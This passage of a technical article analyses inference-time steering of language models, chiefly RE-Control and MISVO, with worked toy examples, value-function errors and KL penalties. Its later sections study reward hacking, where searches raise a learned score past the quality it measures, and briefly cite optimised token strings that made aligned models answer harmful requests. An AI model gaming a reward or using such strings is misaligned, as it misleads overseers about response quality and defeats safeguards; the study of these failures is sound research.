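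In a small example, the pre-logit state has two components, $o = (1, 0)$, and the vocabulary has three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe", with rows $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, so the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the gradient of the value function is $(-0.5, 1)$ at every point, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 4. Each update adds $(-0.25, 0.5)$ to $u$.

| Updates | $u$ | Logits | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Maybe" |
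|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | (−0.25, 0.5) | 1.5, 1.25, 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 3 | (−0.75, 1.5) | 0.5, 1.75, 0 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 0, 2, 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |

The final edit shifts the logits by −2, 1 and 0, so the multipliers are 0.14, 2.72 and 1. "Maybe" becomes slightly more likely even though its logit doesn't change, because the other two tokens together lose probability.

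Each update raises the predicted reward by $\alpha$ times the squared length of the gradient, 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, so four updates raise it by 2.5. Suppose that responses beginning with "Sure" earn 2 on average, those beginning with "Sorry" earn 6, and those beginning with "Maybe" earn 3. The expected reward then rises from 3.07 to 5.25, a gain of 2.19, which is close to the predicted 2.5. After twelve updates, the predicted gain would be 7.5, which would put the expected reward above 10, but the actual expected reward would be 5.94. It can't exceed 6, because an edit at this token only changes the probabilities of the three openings, and the best of them earns 6 on average.

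### Is editing the state more flexible than changing probabilities?

Kong and colleagues found that adding an instruction to the prompt helped RE-Control more than it helped guided decoding. They suggest this might be because editing activations is "more flexible than merely changing the final token probability".

The formula above implies the opposite for the edits they tested. An edit to the pre-logit state amounts to a restricted change to the token probabilities. A guided decoder that can choose any multiplier for each token could reproduce any RE-Control edit by using $\exp((Wu)_i)$ as the multiplier for token $i$. The reverse is impossible in general, because 4,096 numbers can't set 32,000 multipliers independently.

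Adding a fourth token, "Hello", with the row $(0, 2)$ to the toy model shows the restriction. The row for "Sorry" is halfway between the rows for "Sure" and "Hello", so every edit shifts the logit of "Sorry" by the average of the other two shifts. No edit can raise the logit of "Sorry" relative to both of the others. The control signal $(-1, 2)$ still adds 1 to the logit of "Sorry", but it adds 4 to that of "Hello". The probability of "Hello" rises from 0.08 to 0.85, and that of "Sorry" falls from 0.22 to 0.12. A decoder that reweights tokens directly could have multiplied the probability of "Sorry" alone.

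A pre-logit edit also leaves the model's key-value cache unchanged, because every layer stores its keys and values for the current position before the last layer produces $o$. If a steered run and an unsteered run draw the same token, they continue from identical states.

In practice, RE-Control covers more tokens than guided decoding. Kong and colleagues set guided decoding to rank only ten candidate tokens because scoring each one takes extra computation. A single control signal shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary, so it can promote a token that would have ranked twentieth. This wider coverage, rather than flexibility, may explain part of the difference they observed.

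Edits made earlier in the network face the same restriction on the next token, because the last layer still produces a single vector $o'$ and the probabilities are still $\text{softmax}(Wo')$. But they could also affect later tokens, even if they don't change which token comes next. An edit after layer 15 of 32 changes the input to layers 16 to 32, and therefore the keys and values that those layers store for later tokens to use. Editing the stored keys and values directly, as in Plug and Play Language Models, has the same lasting effect.

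Kong and colleagues write that adding control signals to the keys and values "should further improve the performance", but they leave this to future work. They also propose training a value function on every layer and using the layer where it predicts best. Pref-CTRL edits the last layer too, so it provides no evidence on either idea.

Other steering methods intervene at earlier layers. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) adds a correction after each of several chosen layers, and the remaining layers process the corrected state. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), which steers models towards human values, reports that interventions in the final layers often made the text awkward or less fluent, and suggests that later layers have more to do with surface wording. Its method edits individual neurons in layers 11 to 26 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct,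 so the finding may not carry over to small gradient steps, but it gives a reason to doubt that the last layer is the best place to steer.

### From a higher prediction to a better response

The case for RE-Control rests on a short argument:

- The value function predicts the final reward from states that occur when the unsteered model writes.
- The edit moves the current state to one with a higher predicted reward.
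- Therefore, the response will earn a higher reward.

Tests of similar functions gave mixed evidence that the predictions are accurate, but suppose they are perfect. Raising the prediction is nearly automatic, since a small enough step along its gradient always does so. Some methods can also set the size of the increase. Cheng and Amo Alonso train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression on hidden states, and make the smallest correction that brings its score into an allowed range. For a probe with weights $(3, 4)$ and a state that scores 1, adding $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the score to 6. Their guarantee covers the hidden state, and they state that extending it to the text requires rigid assumptions.

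The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the prediction must also remain correct *after* the edit. A function can be right about every natural state but wrong about every edited one. Suppose the two components of the state are always equal in natural text, and the expected reward equals their shared value. Then $V = o_1$, $V = o_2$ and $V = 2o_1 - o_2$ all predict perfectly on natural text, and no amount of training data from the unsteered model can distinguish them. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, so a gradient step would change only the first component, only the second, or both in opposite directions. All three steps would produce a state that never occurs in natural text.

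RE-Control has a more specific version of this problem. In natural text, the pre-logit state $o$ and the stored keys and values come from the same context. Adding an edit $u$ changes $o$ but not the keys and values. The value function takes only the pre-logit state as input, so it returns the reward typical of conversations in which $o + u$ would arise naturally. But the model is still continuing the original conversation, and the edit has only slightly changed the probabilities for the next token.

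#### A direction with little effect on the next token

If we add a third component to the state in the toy example and give every token a zero there in the output matrix, the matrix ignores that component. If the value function has the gradient $(0, 0, 3)$, four updates of size 0.5 give $u = (0, 0, 6)$ and raise the predicted reward by 18, but the token probabilities don't change. Entesari and colleagues note that any edit that shifts every logit by the same amount also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

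A real output matrix may have no such direction, but many edits come close at a particular position. To a first approximation, the KL divergence that an edit causes is half the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its original probability, so large shifts to improbable tokens add little to it. With only two possible tokens, adding 1 to the logit of the second raises its probability from 50% to 73% if they started out equally likely, but only from 1% to 2.7% if the model was 99% sure of the first. In the latter case, the model will almost always write what it would have written anyway.

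The value function can use the scores of thousands of unlikely tokens, so part of its gradient may go into shifting those scores. At first this barely changes which tokens are sampled. Suppose 5,000 tokens each have a probability of one in a million, or 0.5% in total. Adding 2 to all their logits raises the total to 3.6%, while adding 5 instead raises it to 43%. An edit can therefore raise the predicted reward for many steps without improving the response, and then suddenly damage it.

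#### A value function that recognises easy prompts

Suppose requests for recipes always get a reward of 5 and tax questions always get 1, whatever the model writes. Let the first component of the state be 1 for recipes and 0 for tax. Then $V(o) = 1 + 4o_1$ predicts every reward exactly. On a tax question, a single update with $\alpha = 0.25$ adds 1 to the first component and raises the prediction from 1 to 5. The actual reward stays at 1 because the reward model is still scoring an answer to a tax question. In a more realistic case, the edit would also make words from recipes more likely, and the reward would fall.

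The prompt is a confounder because it influences both the hidden state and the reward. This creates a correlation between them that editing the state can't exploit. Another part of the correlation is useful, because if answers to the *same* question get higher rewards when they begin with "Sorry", then raising the probability of "Sorry" helps. The value function learns from both parts, and its training loss doesn't push it to separate them.

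RE-Control's training data contain only one response per prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether a high reward came from an easy prompt or a good response. Sampling several responses per prompt and subtracting their average reward from each response's reward would remove the prompt's contribution from the target. Pref-CTRL's margin loss does something similar, but only for final states. It uses the difference between two responses' values, so an error that adds the same amount to both cancels out.

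### Evidence on predicting and causing

The best direction for detecting a property and the best direction for producing it can differ even when the data are perfect. Suppose that true statements differ from false ones by 1 in the first component of the hidden state, on average, and not at all in the second. Within each group, each component has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they mostly rise and fall together. Ranking statements by the first component alone would place a random true statement above a random false one 76% of the time. The best detector, $(1, -0.9)$, subtracts 0.9 times the second component from the first, which cancels most of the shared variation and raises this to 95%. Used as a steering vector, it changes the second component almost as much as the first, even though the second has the same average for true and false statements. The difference between the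 group averages, $(1, 0)$, is a worse detector, but steering along it changes only the component whose average differs between the groups.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between these two types in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment ranked examples correctly 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in averages. But directions nearer the difference in averages steered better in every model. In a check across ten layers, this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

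How much this mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction that detected it best had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. So a direction learned by prediction usually pushes the right way, but its effect may be much weaker than it could be. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that nobody should reuse a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers.

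No single alternative is always best, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes attempts to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when its instructions conflict. The average of four probes did best, scoring up to 0.53 on the paper's measure of success. The difference in averages reached only 0.16 and caused refusals and repetition.

Both sets of experiments used single directions for simple concepts in the model's residual stream. RE-Control's value function is a nonlinear network that predicts a reward, and its gradient varies with the state. But subtracting irrelevant variation also reduces the squared error the network is trained on, so there is no reason to expect the gradient to avoid the problem. RE-Control's fixed-vector baseline doesn't help answer the question, because it also uses the weights of a predictor. A more informative comparison would use the average difference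 between high-reward and low-reward states for the same prompts.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the closest test of steering with a predictor of *success*. Kirin trained probes on the hidden states of Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token, to predict whether the model would solve logic puzzles correctly. After only 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, a probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 68% of the time on 1,164 difficult puzzles. A baseline that used the model's confidence in its tokens and simple facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof, was also right 68% of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy could therefore have come from recognizing which puzzles were hard.

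Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same puzzle, which rules out difficulty as an explanation. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for the baseline. Hidden states seem to contain some information about how a particular response is going. But similar tests on school maths problems and on a related model gave 53% and 57%, too close to chance to show an effect.

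Kirin tried to turn such predictions into better answers using seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the probe's weights and, as in RE-Control, the gradient of its score. None consistently increased the number of correct answers. One trained steering module raised the reward during training but did no better on twelve new tasks than a random direction of the same size. A probe did pick correct answers from finished samples more often than chance, though simple features such as length did about as well. The steering results are a reason for caution but don't rule out the method, because the tests were small and the directions came from older probes rather than the one that passed the same-puzzle test. Correctness on a logic puzzle may also be harder to steer than tone or willingness to refuse.

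RE-Control most directly needs a value function that can tell good continuations from bad ones when the earlier text is the same. *VinePPO* (2024), a reinforcement learning paper, reports a test of this ability in the value networks that PPO uses when training models to solve maths problems. The model wrote five possible next steps from the same starting point, and the experiment checked whether the value network gave the highest score to the step most likely to lead to a correct solution. For most of training, the network did little better than chance. Its errors also grew later in the solution, where the text was less like its training data.

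*TPPO* (2026) describes a related weakness. It tested whether the value network's predictions rose and fell at the same points in a response as estimates from sampled continuations. Further training didn't reliably improve the agreement. These changes can be large. In one response, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the estimated chance of success by 99 percentage points. PPO's value networks have a harder task than RE-Control's in one respect, because the model they evaluate keeps changing during training. Still, a value function that can't reliably rank possible next steps provides little basis for choosing which tokens to make more likely.

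A direction that causes the intended behaviour may still not improve the answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Steering raised the share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points when the models had answered inconsistently across repeated attempts, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction with the same side effect. The share rose by only 2 to 5 points for wrong answers that the models gave consistently. Steering rarely corrected a wrong answer, and a random direction did so about as often. Steering worked mainly where the model was already undecided, as one would expect from the arithmetic of token probabilities.

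### A gradient that measures the effect of an edit

It is possible to compute a direction without assuming that predictions hold for edited states. For one token, the expected reward after an edit is the sum of each token's new probability times the average reward that follows it, $Q_i$. At $u = 0$, the gradient of this sum is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(Q_i - \bar{Q})\, w_i, \qquad \bar{Q} = \sum_i p_i\, Q_i$$

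where $w_i$ is the row of the output matrix for token $i$. Tokens that lead to above-average rewards pull the state towards their rows, and the others push it away. In the toy example, with rewards of 2, 6 and 3, this gives $(-0.70, 0.72)$, which is fairly close to the assumed gradient of $(-0.5, 1)$. Directions that leave the token probabilities unchanged have a slope of zero. So does everything about a prompt that makes it easy or hard, because a constant added to every reward cancels out.

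Entesari and colleagues estimate this kind of gradient by sampling. Their method, MISVO, generates several complete responses to the user's prompt with the current control signals and scores each one. It then moves each control signal towards the rows of the tokens in responses that scored above the average of the others, and away from the rows of the tokens in responses that scored below it. MISVO uses no value function, and its scores reflect the effects of its own edits. But it needs many complete responses for every prompt, 256 in its smaller experiments, whereas RE-Control generates one.

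The same idea could be used to test RE-Control directly, though Kong and colleagues don't report such a test. One could apply a single edit at each of a sample of positions, let the unsteered model finish the response many times, and compare the average change in reward with the change the value function predicted. A random edit that changes the token probabilities by the same amount would serve as the control. If the predicted and actual changes agreed, the missing premise would hold, at least for edits of that size.

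## Exploiting the reward, and limiting how far the model is moved

A search for high-scoring responses also finds responses whose scores are too high. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, means raising a learned score until it no longer tracks the quality it is meant to measure. This can happen in two ways in RE-Control, which raises a value function's prediction of a reward model's score. The prediction can be higher than the reward model's actual score, and that score can itself overrate the response.

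### Two stacked errors

The reward model stands in for human judgement, and the value function stands in for the reward model. For an edit $u$, let $J(u)$ be how good people would find the finished response on average, $R(u)$ the average score from the reward model, and $V(u)$ the value function's prediction. If all three use the same scale, then

$$V(u) = J(u) + \big(R(u) - J(u)\big) + \big(V(u) - R(u)\big)$$

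The first bracket is the reward model's error and the second is the value function's error. Gradient ascent raises the total, regardless of which part increases. Suppose an edit raises the prediction by 3 points, but the reward model's score rises by only 1 and the quality falls by 0.5. The value function's error has then grown by 2 points and the reward model's error by 1.5.

Scoring the finished text with the reward model reveals the value function's error, but detecting the reward model's own error requires human raters or a judge that doesn't make the same mistakes.

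### Why a gradient search finds errors

Even small errors in a value function's gradient can mislead a search. Suppose that the true gradient of the expected reward has length 1, and that the network's gradient has an error of about 0.05 in each of its 4,096 components, positive as often as negative. Along a random direction these errors mostly cancel, so the predicted change for a step of length 1 is off by only about 0.05. But a step along the network's gradient tends to move each component in the direction of its error, so the errors add up, with a combined length of 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2. A step of length 1 in this direction raises the predicted reward by about 3.35, but the true expected reward by only about 0.30.

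Longer edits do worse if the damage to the text grows with the square of their length. If the damage is 0.05 times the squared length, the gain peaks at 0.45 for an edit of length 3. An edit of length 6 gains nothing, even though the prediction has risen by 20.

Best-of-N has a milder form of the problem. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring response's score is probably too high, and the overestimate grows with the number of responses. But best-of-N only picks from responses that the original model wrote, while a gradient search can reach inputs unlike the value function's training data. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) cites research in which optimised token strings reliably got aligned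 language models to answer harmful requests, and the same strings worked on several models.

### Steering RE-Control too hard

Kong and colleagues varied RE-Control's step size and number of updates on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, with Vicuna-7B as the language model. As the step size grew, the average reward rose and then fell. As the number of updates grew, the reward rose, fell and rose again. Diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero, which Kong and colleagues call evidence of over-optimisation. Their diversity score is the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the response that are unique. If half the sequences of each length were repeats, the score would still be 0.125, so a score near zero means the model is repeating the same few words.

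The reward in these curves comes from the reward model, so the falls are evidence against the value function, which led the search to states whose finished text the reward model scored lower. The second rise is harder to interpret, because if the text had already collapsed into repetition, the higher reward would be an error in the reward model.

Kong and colleagues instead explain the effect of step size by saying that large steps fail to compute the control signal accurately. A value function with a single peak shows how this can happen. Let $V(x) = 2 - |x - 1|$ and start at $x = 0$, where the value is 1. Steps of 0.5 reach the peak in two updates. A step of 3 lands at $x = 3$, where the value is 0, and the next step returns to the start. The large steps fail to raise the value function's score, whereas over-optimisation raises it. Plotting the value function's prediction next to the reward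 would distinguish the two explanations, but Kong and colleagues plot only reward, diversity and coherence.

They also measured how often GPT-4 preferred RE-Control's responses as they allowed more updates per token, which takes more computing time. The win rate rose and then fell, which they attribute to reward hacking. Because GPT-4 is a separate judge, either error could have caused the decline.

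Kong and colleagues chose the settings by the sum of reward, diversity and coherence. This guards well against errors in the value function, because settings that exploit them produce text with a low reward. It guards less well against errors in the reward model, which can show up only in the diversity and coherence scores. On HH-RLHF, the unsteered Vicuna-7B scored 0.82 for diversity and 0.57 for coherence, so even if both fell to zero, that would lower the sum by about 1.4, and a larger gain in reward would outweigh it.

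### Reward hacking with frozen weights

Over-optimisation is hard to measure because nobody knows the true score. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton got round this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training "proxy" reward models on its preferences. According to *Reward Under Attack*, they found that larger reward models delay the decline in true quality but don't prevent it.

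Khalaf and colleagues applied the same design to methods that choose among finished responses. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt, and proxies with 44 million parameters scored the responses to 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as best-of-N chose from more responses.

In a simpler experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy exact except at the top of its range, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. If the faulty range covers the top 5% of responses, best-of-N picks a response from it 5% of the time with one sample, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty. Soft best-of-N instead draws one of the candidates at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is the proxy score, so it doesn't always pick the top-scoring one. From about fifty samples, it earned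 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

They also prove that, as N grows, best-of-N's expected true reward has at most one turning point, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The result allows for proxies that never cause a decline, although reward hacking is described as inevitable in the theorem's title. A single peak is easy to find in practice, given a sample of true scores from a source such as a more expensive judge. RE-Control has no such guarantee. Its reward curve turned at least twice as the number of updates grew, so the first peak may not be the best, and a test at a few settings may miss a decline between them.

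Evidence on other remedies is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-N, but also reports that results kept improving as N grew under its own selection rule. That rule uses pessimism, a reinforcement learning principle, to discount high scores that have little evidence behind them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N on models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidates, no single strength was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper describes the improvement as modest.

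RE-Control's value function has more in common with process reward models, which score a solution step by step as the model writes it. *Reward Under Attack* reports that language models trained to maximize such scores reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, and that part of the gain came from stylistic shortcuts. That training changed the models' weights, which RE-Control leaves frozen, but it shows that a learned score for unfinished text can rise almost to its maximum without the answers improving.

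### Small errors over a long response

RE-Control makes a new edit at every token, up to 128 times per response in Kong and colleagues' experiments, so errors too small to matter at one token can build up. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses this build-up in value-guided decoding. The paper doesn't test edits to hidden states, but the mechanism should carry over, because a pre-logit edit is a restricted way of reweighting the same token probabilities.

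In their first example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The ideal generator therefore writes *a* and *b* equally often. The value function is exact except that it overrates any text ending in *a*, here by 10%. Guided decoding writes *a* 52.4% of the time and *b* 47.6%. The table compares the resulting responses with the ideal ones using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

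| Length of response | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The distance grows with the square root of the length until it approaches its maximum of 1. The responses lose no reward in this case, since they all still avoid c, but they become easy to tell apart from the ideal ones.

In a second example, guided decoding does lose reward. The tokens are 0 and 1, and the reward is the share of ones. The value function is correct but one token late, so it can't help choose the next token. The ideal generator writes a one 73% of the time, while guided decoding does so only 50% of the time, the same as with no value function. The late value shows whether the *previous* token was a mistake, but a method that never revises earlier tokens can't use this.

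The VGB algorithm can delete tokens as well as add them. Half the time it does neither, which the convergence proof requires. Otherwise, it chooses between adding a token and deleting the last one. The weight for adding a token is the token's original probability times the value of the resulting text, and the weight for deleting is the value of the current text. If the value function overrates a partial response by 10%, the weight for entering it and the weight for leaving it by deletion both rise by 10%, and in the long run the error cancels.

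This works fully only if VGB scores finished responses with the true reward and the value errors stay within a fixed factor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB's finished responses then come as close as desired to the ideal distribution, however long they are. If the final score is also imperfect, or the errors are small only on average, they prove the weaker result that VGB still gives most of the ideal generator's typical responses a reasonable probability. In RE-Control, this means backtracking can repair the value function's error if the reward model scores the finished text, but it can't repair the reward model's own error.

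The repair takes a lot of computation. The number of steps the proof requires grows with the square of the response's length, and because a walk may end on an unfinished response and have to start again, the total grows with the cube. For 128 tokens, the cube is about two million, before any constants. In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first finished response. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote Python test cases, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, against 92.2 for guided decoding, with no clear difference on two other measures. The researchers say the benefits largely came with extra computation.

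Better training could also stop errors from building up. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't build up if the value function is consistent, meaning that the value of each partial response equals the average of the function's own values one token later. This is the Bellman equation without the requirement that the final rewards be right. RE-Control's bootstrapped loss pushes the value function towards consistency, which is a reason to prefer it to training on final rewards alone. That reason is weaker when the network's only input is the pre-logit state.

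### Limiting an edit by its length

RE-Control's objective includes a penalty $\lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$ to prevent over-optimisation. Kong and colleagues call limiting the size and number of steps equivalent to this penalty, but the equivalence is only approximate unless the gradient $g$ is constant. With a constant gradient, maximising $g^\top u - \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2$ gives $u = g/(2\lambda)$, and $n$ steps of size $\alpha$ give $u = \alpha n g$, so the results match when $\lambda = 1/(2\alpha n)$. For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, where $\alpha n$ was 15, this gives $\lambda \approx 0.033$.

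Both forms limit the length of the edit, which is a poor measure of its effect. In the example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe", the control signals $(-1, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$ have the same length. The first changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, a KL divergence of 0.74. The second changes them to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01, a KL divergence of 0.18.

### Measuring an edit by its effect

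Entesari and colleagues replace the squared length in MISVO with an estimate of the KL divergence itself. Let $\delta = Wu$ be the list of logit shifts, $p$ the original probabilities and $p'$ the new ones. The exact divergence at one token is

$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = A(z) - A(z + \delta) + \sum_i p'_i\, \delta_i, \qquad A(z) = \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

where $z$ is the list of original logits. For $u = (-1, 2)$ the shifts are −2, 1 and 0, and the formula gives 2.41 − 2.24 + 0.57 = 0.74.

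The divergence is zero when $u$ is zero and can't be negative, so it has no slope there, and the leading term for small edits is quadratic:

$$\text{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top F u, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction of $u$. Here it is also the covariance matrix of the output matrix's rows, with each row weighted by its token's probability. In the example,

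$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & -0.14 \\ -0.14 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The quantity $u^\top F u$ is the variance of the logit shifts under the original probabilities. The shifts of −2, 1 and 0 have a weighted mean of −1.09 and a variance of 1.73, so the quadratic estimate is half the variance, or 0.86, compared with the exact value of 0.74. An edit that raises every logit equally has zero variance, so it rightly incurs no penalty.

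The estimate is reliable only for small edits, as the same gradient step shows when repeated:

| Updates | Squared length of $u$ | Exact KL | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 45 | 1.33 | 7.77 |

The exact divergence can't exceed 1.41 as "Sorry" approaches certainty, but the estimate keeps growing. Overestimating the divergence is fairly harmless because it makes the penalty too strong, but underestimating it is more dangerous. In the earlier example of an edit that adds 5 to the logits of 5,000 very unlikely tokens, the exact KL is 1.58, but the quadratic estimate is 0.06, about 25 times too low. The penalty would do little to prevent an edit that fills the text with words the model would almost never use. Entesari and colleagues state that neither quantity is an upper bound on the other.

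### From one token to a whole response

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the text that the *steered* model writes. The control signal at position $t$ affects this sum directly, by changing the probabilities at that position, and indirectly, because a different token there changes the later contexts. MISVO's penalty omits the indirect effect. It also uses an average matrix $\bar{F}_t$, computed once from text that the unsteered model wrote.

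Entesari and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error in the gradient. With $B$ for the most that $W$ can stretch a vector and $N_v$ for the size of the vocabulary,

$$\big\lVert \nabla_{u_t} \text{KL} - \bar{F}_t u_t \big\rVert \le 3B^3 \lVert u_t \rVert^2 + \sqrt{N_v}\, B^3 \lVert u_t \rVert \sum_{s<t} \lVert u_s \rVert + B^3 \sum_{s>t} \lVert u_s \rVert^2$$

The first term on the right comes from holding the matrix fixed while $u_t$ grows, the second from using unsteered text, and the third from ignoring the effect on later contexts. Each term is the product of two lengths, so halving every edit halves the penalty's gradient but cuts the bound on its error to a quarter. The approximation is therefore good when the edits are small enough.

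"Small enough" can be very small. The penalty's gradient has length at most $B^2\lVert u_t \rVert$, and the first error term alone exceeds that once $u_t$ is longer than $1/(3B)$. In the toy example this threshold is 0.15, and the first update has length 0.56. But the bound is for the worst case, and the estimated KL after that update is only 12% too low. Entesari and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy for large edits or over many updates.

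### How MISVO works

Because MISVO estimates the reward gradient from sampled responses and not from a value function, only the reward model's error remains to exploit. For each prompt it proceeds as follows:

1. Set a control signal $u_t$ to zero for every position in the response.
2. Generate $K$ responses with the current signals and score each one.
3. Subtract from each reward $R_i$ the average reward $\bar{R}_i$ of the other responses.
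4. Estimate the reward gradient $g_t$ at each position from these differences.
5. Replace $u_t$ with $u_t + \eta\,(g_t - \lambda \bar{F}_t u_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until they have run $N$ times, then return the highest-scoring response from any round.

The estimate in step 4 is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar{R}_i)\,\big(w_{i,t} - \bar{w}_{i,t}\big)$$

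where $w_{i,t}$ is the output matrix's row for the token that response $i$ has at position $t$, and $\bar{w}_{i,t}$ is the average row under the current probabilities.

Suppose three one-word responses are "Sure", "Sorry" and "Sure", with rewards of 2, 6 and 2. Subtracting the average of the other two rewards from each reward gives −2, 4 and −2. The resulting gradient estimate is $(-1.33, 1.33)$, a noisy version of the exact gradient, $(-0.70, 0.72)$. With a step size of 0.1, the first control signal is $(-0.13, 0.13)$. The penalty has no effect until the second round, because $u_t$ starts at zero, which makes $\bar{F}_t u_t$ zero in the first round.

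The first $K$ responses come from the unsteered model, so MISVO reuses them to estimate $\bar{F}_t$. It computes the product $\bar{F}_t u_t$ directly by multiplying by $W$ and then by its transpose, without building the matrix $\bar{F}_t$.

Within a round, MISVO uses a fixed control signal for each token position, whereas RE-Control's signals depend on the context. The fortieth token, for example, gets the same signal whatever the first thirty-nine were. MISVO adapts to prompts by running the search again for each one.

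### Results, cost and failures

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models. They used 500 prompts from SHP with a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, and 120 programming problems from MBPP+ with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. They compared MISVO with best-of-N and with AISP, the importance-sampling method of Kanai and colleagues, which has its own KL penalty. Every method generated 256 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the other two. The scores are for the best response each method found, and for AISP on MBPP+ the table gives the better of two settings.

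| Model and task | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, SHP | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma3-4B, SHP | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 (14B), SHP | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, MBPP+ | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma3-4B, MBPP+ | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, MBPP+ | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Entesari and colleagues count six wins out of seven for MISVO, but one of these, Llama-3-8B on MBPP+, is a tie with best-of-N. For Gemma3-4B on MBPP+, MISVO's lead over AISP is about two problems in 120, no more than the variation between runs. On SHP, MISVO leads best-of-N by 0.44 to 1.02 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer MISVO's responses 61% to 73% of the time, if the reward model's scores were still trustworthy after this kind of search. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the same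 reward model guided the search and scored the results, as Entesari and colleagues acknowledge. MISVO's diversity and coherence scores stayed close to best-of-N's, which rules out a collapse into repetition but not subtler exploitation.

They also measured how far each method moved LFM2.5-1.2B on 100 SHP prompts, using the total KL divergence per response on text from the unsteered model.

| Method | Reward | Length of edits | KL |
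|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same search, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| Same search, direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| Same search, squared-length penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 304 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | – | – |

These figures confirm that an edit's length is a poor guide to its effect. AISP's edits were more than five times as long as those of the search without a penalty, but their KL divergence was less than twice as large. MISVO's divergence was 71% lower than that search's, and its reward was slightly higher.

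These results are weaker evidence that the Fisher penalty is better than a squared-length one. The squared-length penalty left the model almost unmoved, so it was probably too strong, and a weaker one might have done better. Its reward was also half a point below best-of-256, although 256 samples from a nearly unchanged model should score about the same, so something other than the type of penalty may have affected the results. In a separate test with one random seed, recomputing the Fisher matrix for the steered model, which should bring the penalty closer to the true KL, lowered the reward from 9.26 to 8.92, so the accuracy of the approximation may not be the reason MISVO works.

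MISVO is also "minimally invasive" only in a relative sense, because it clearly moves the model much further than reranking does. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most 4.5, about a tenth of MISVO's, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because MISVO's comes from unsteered text.

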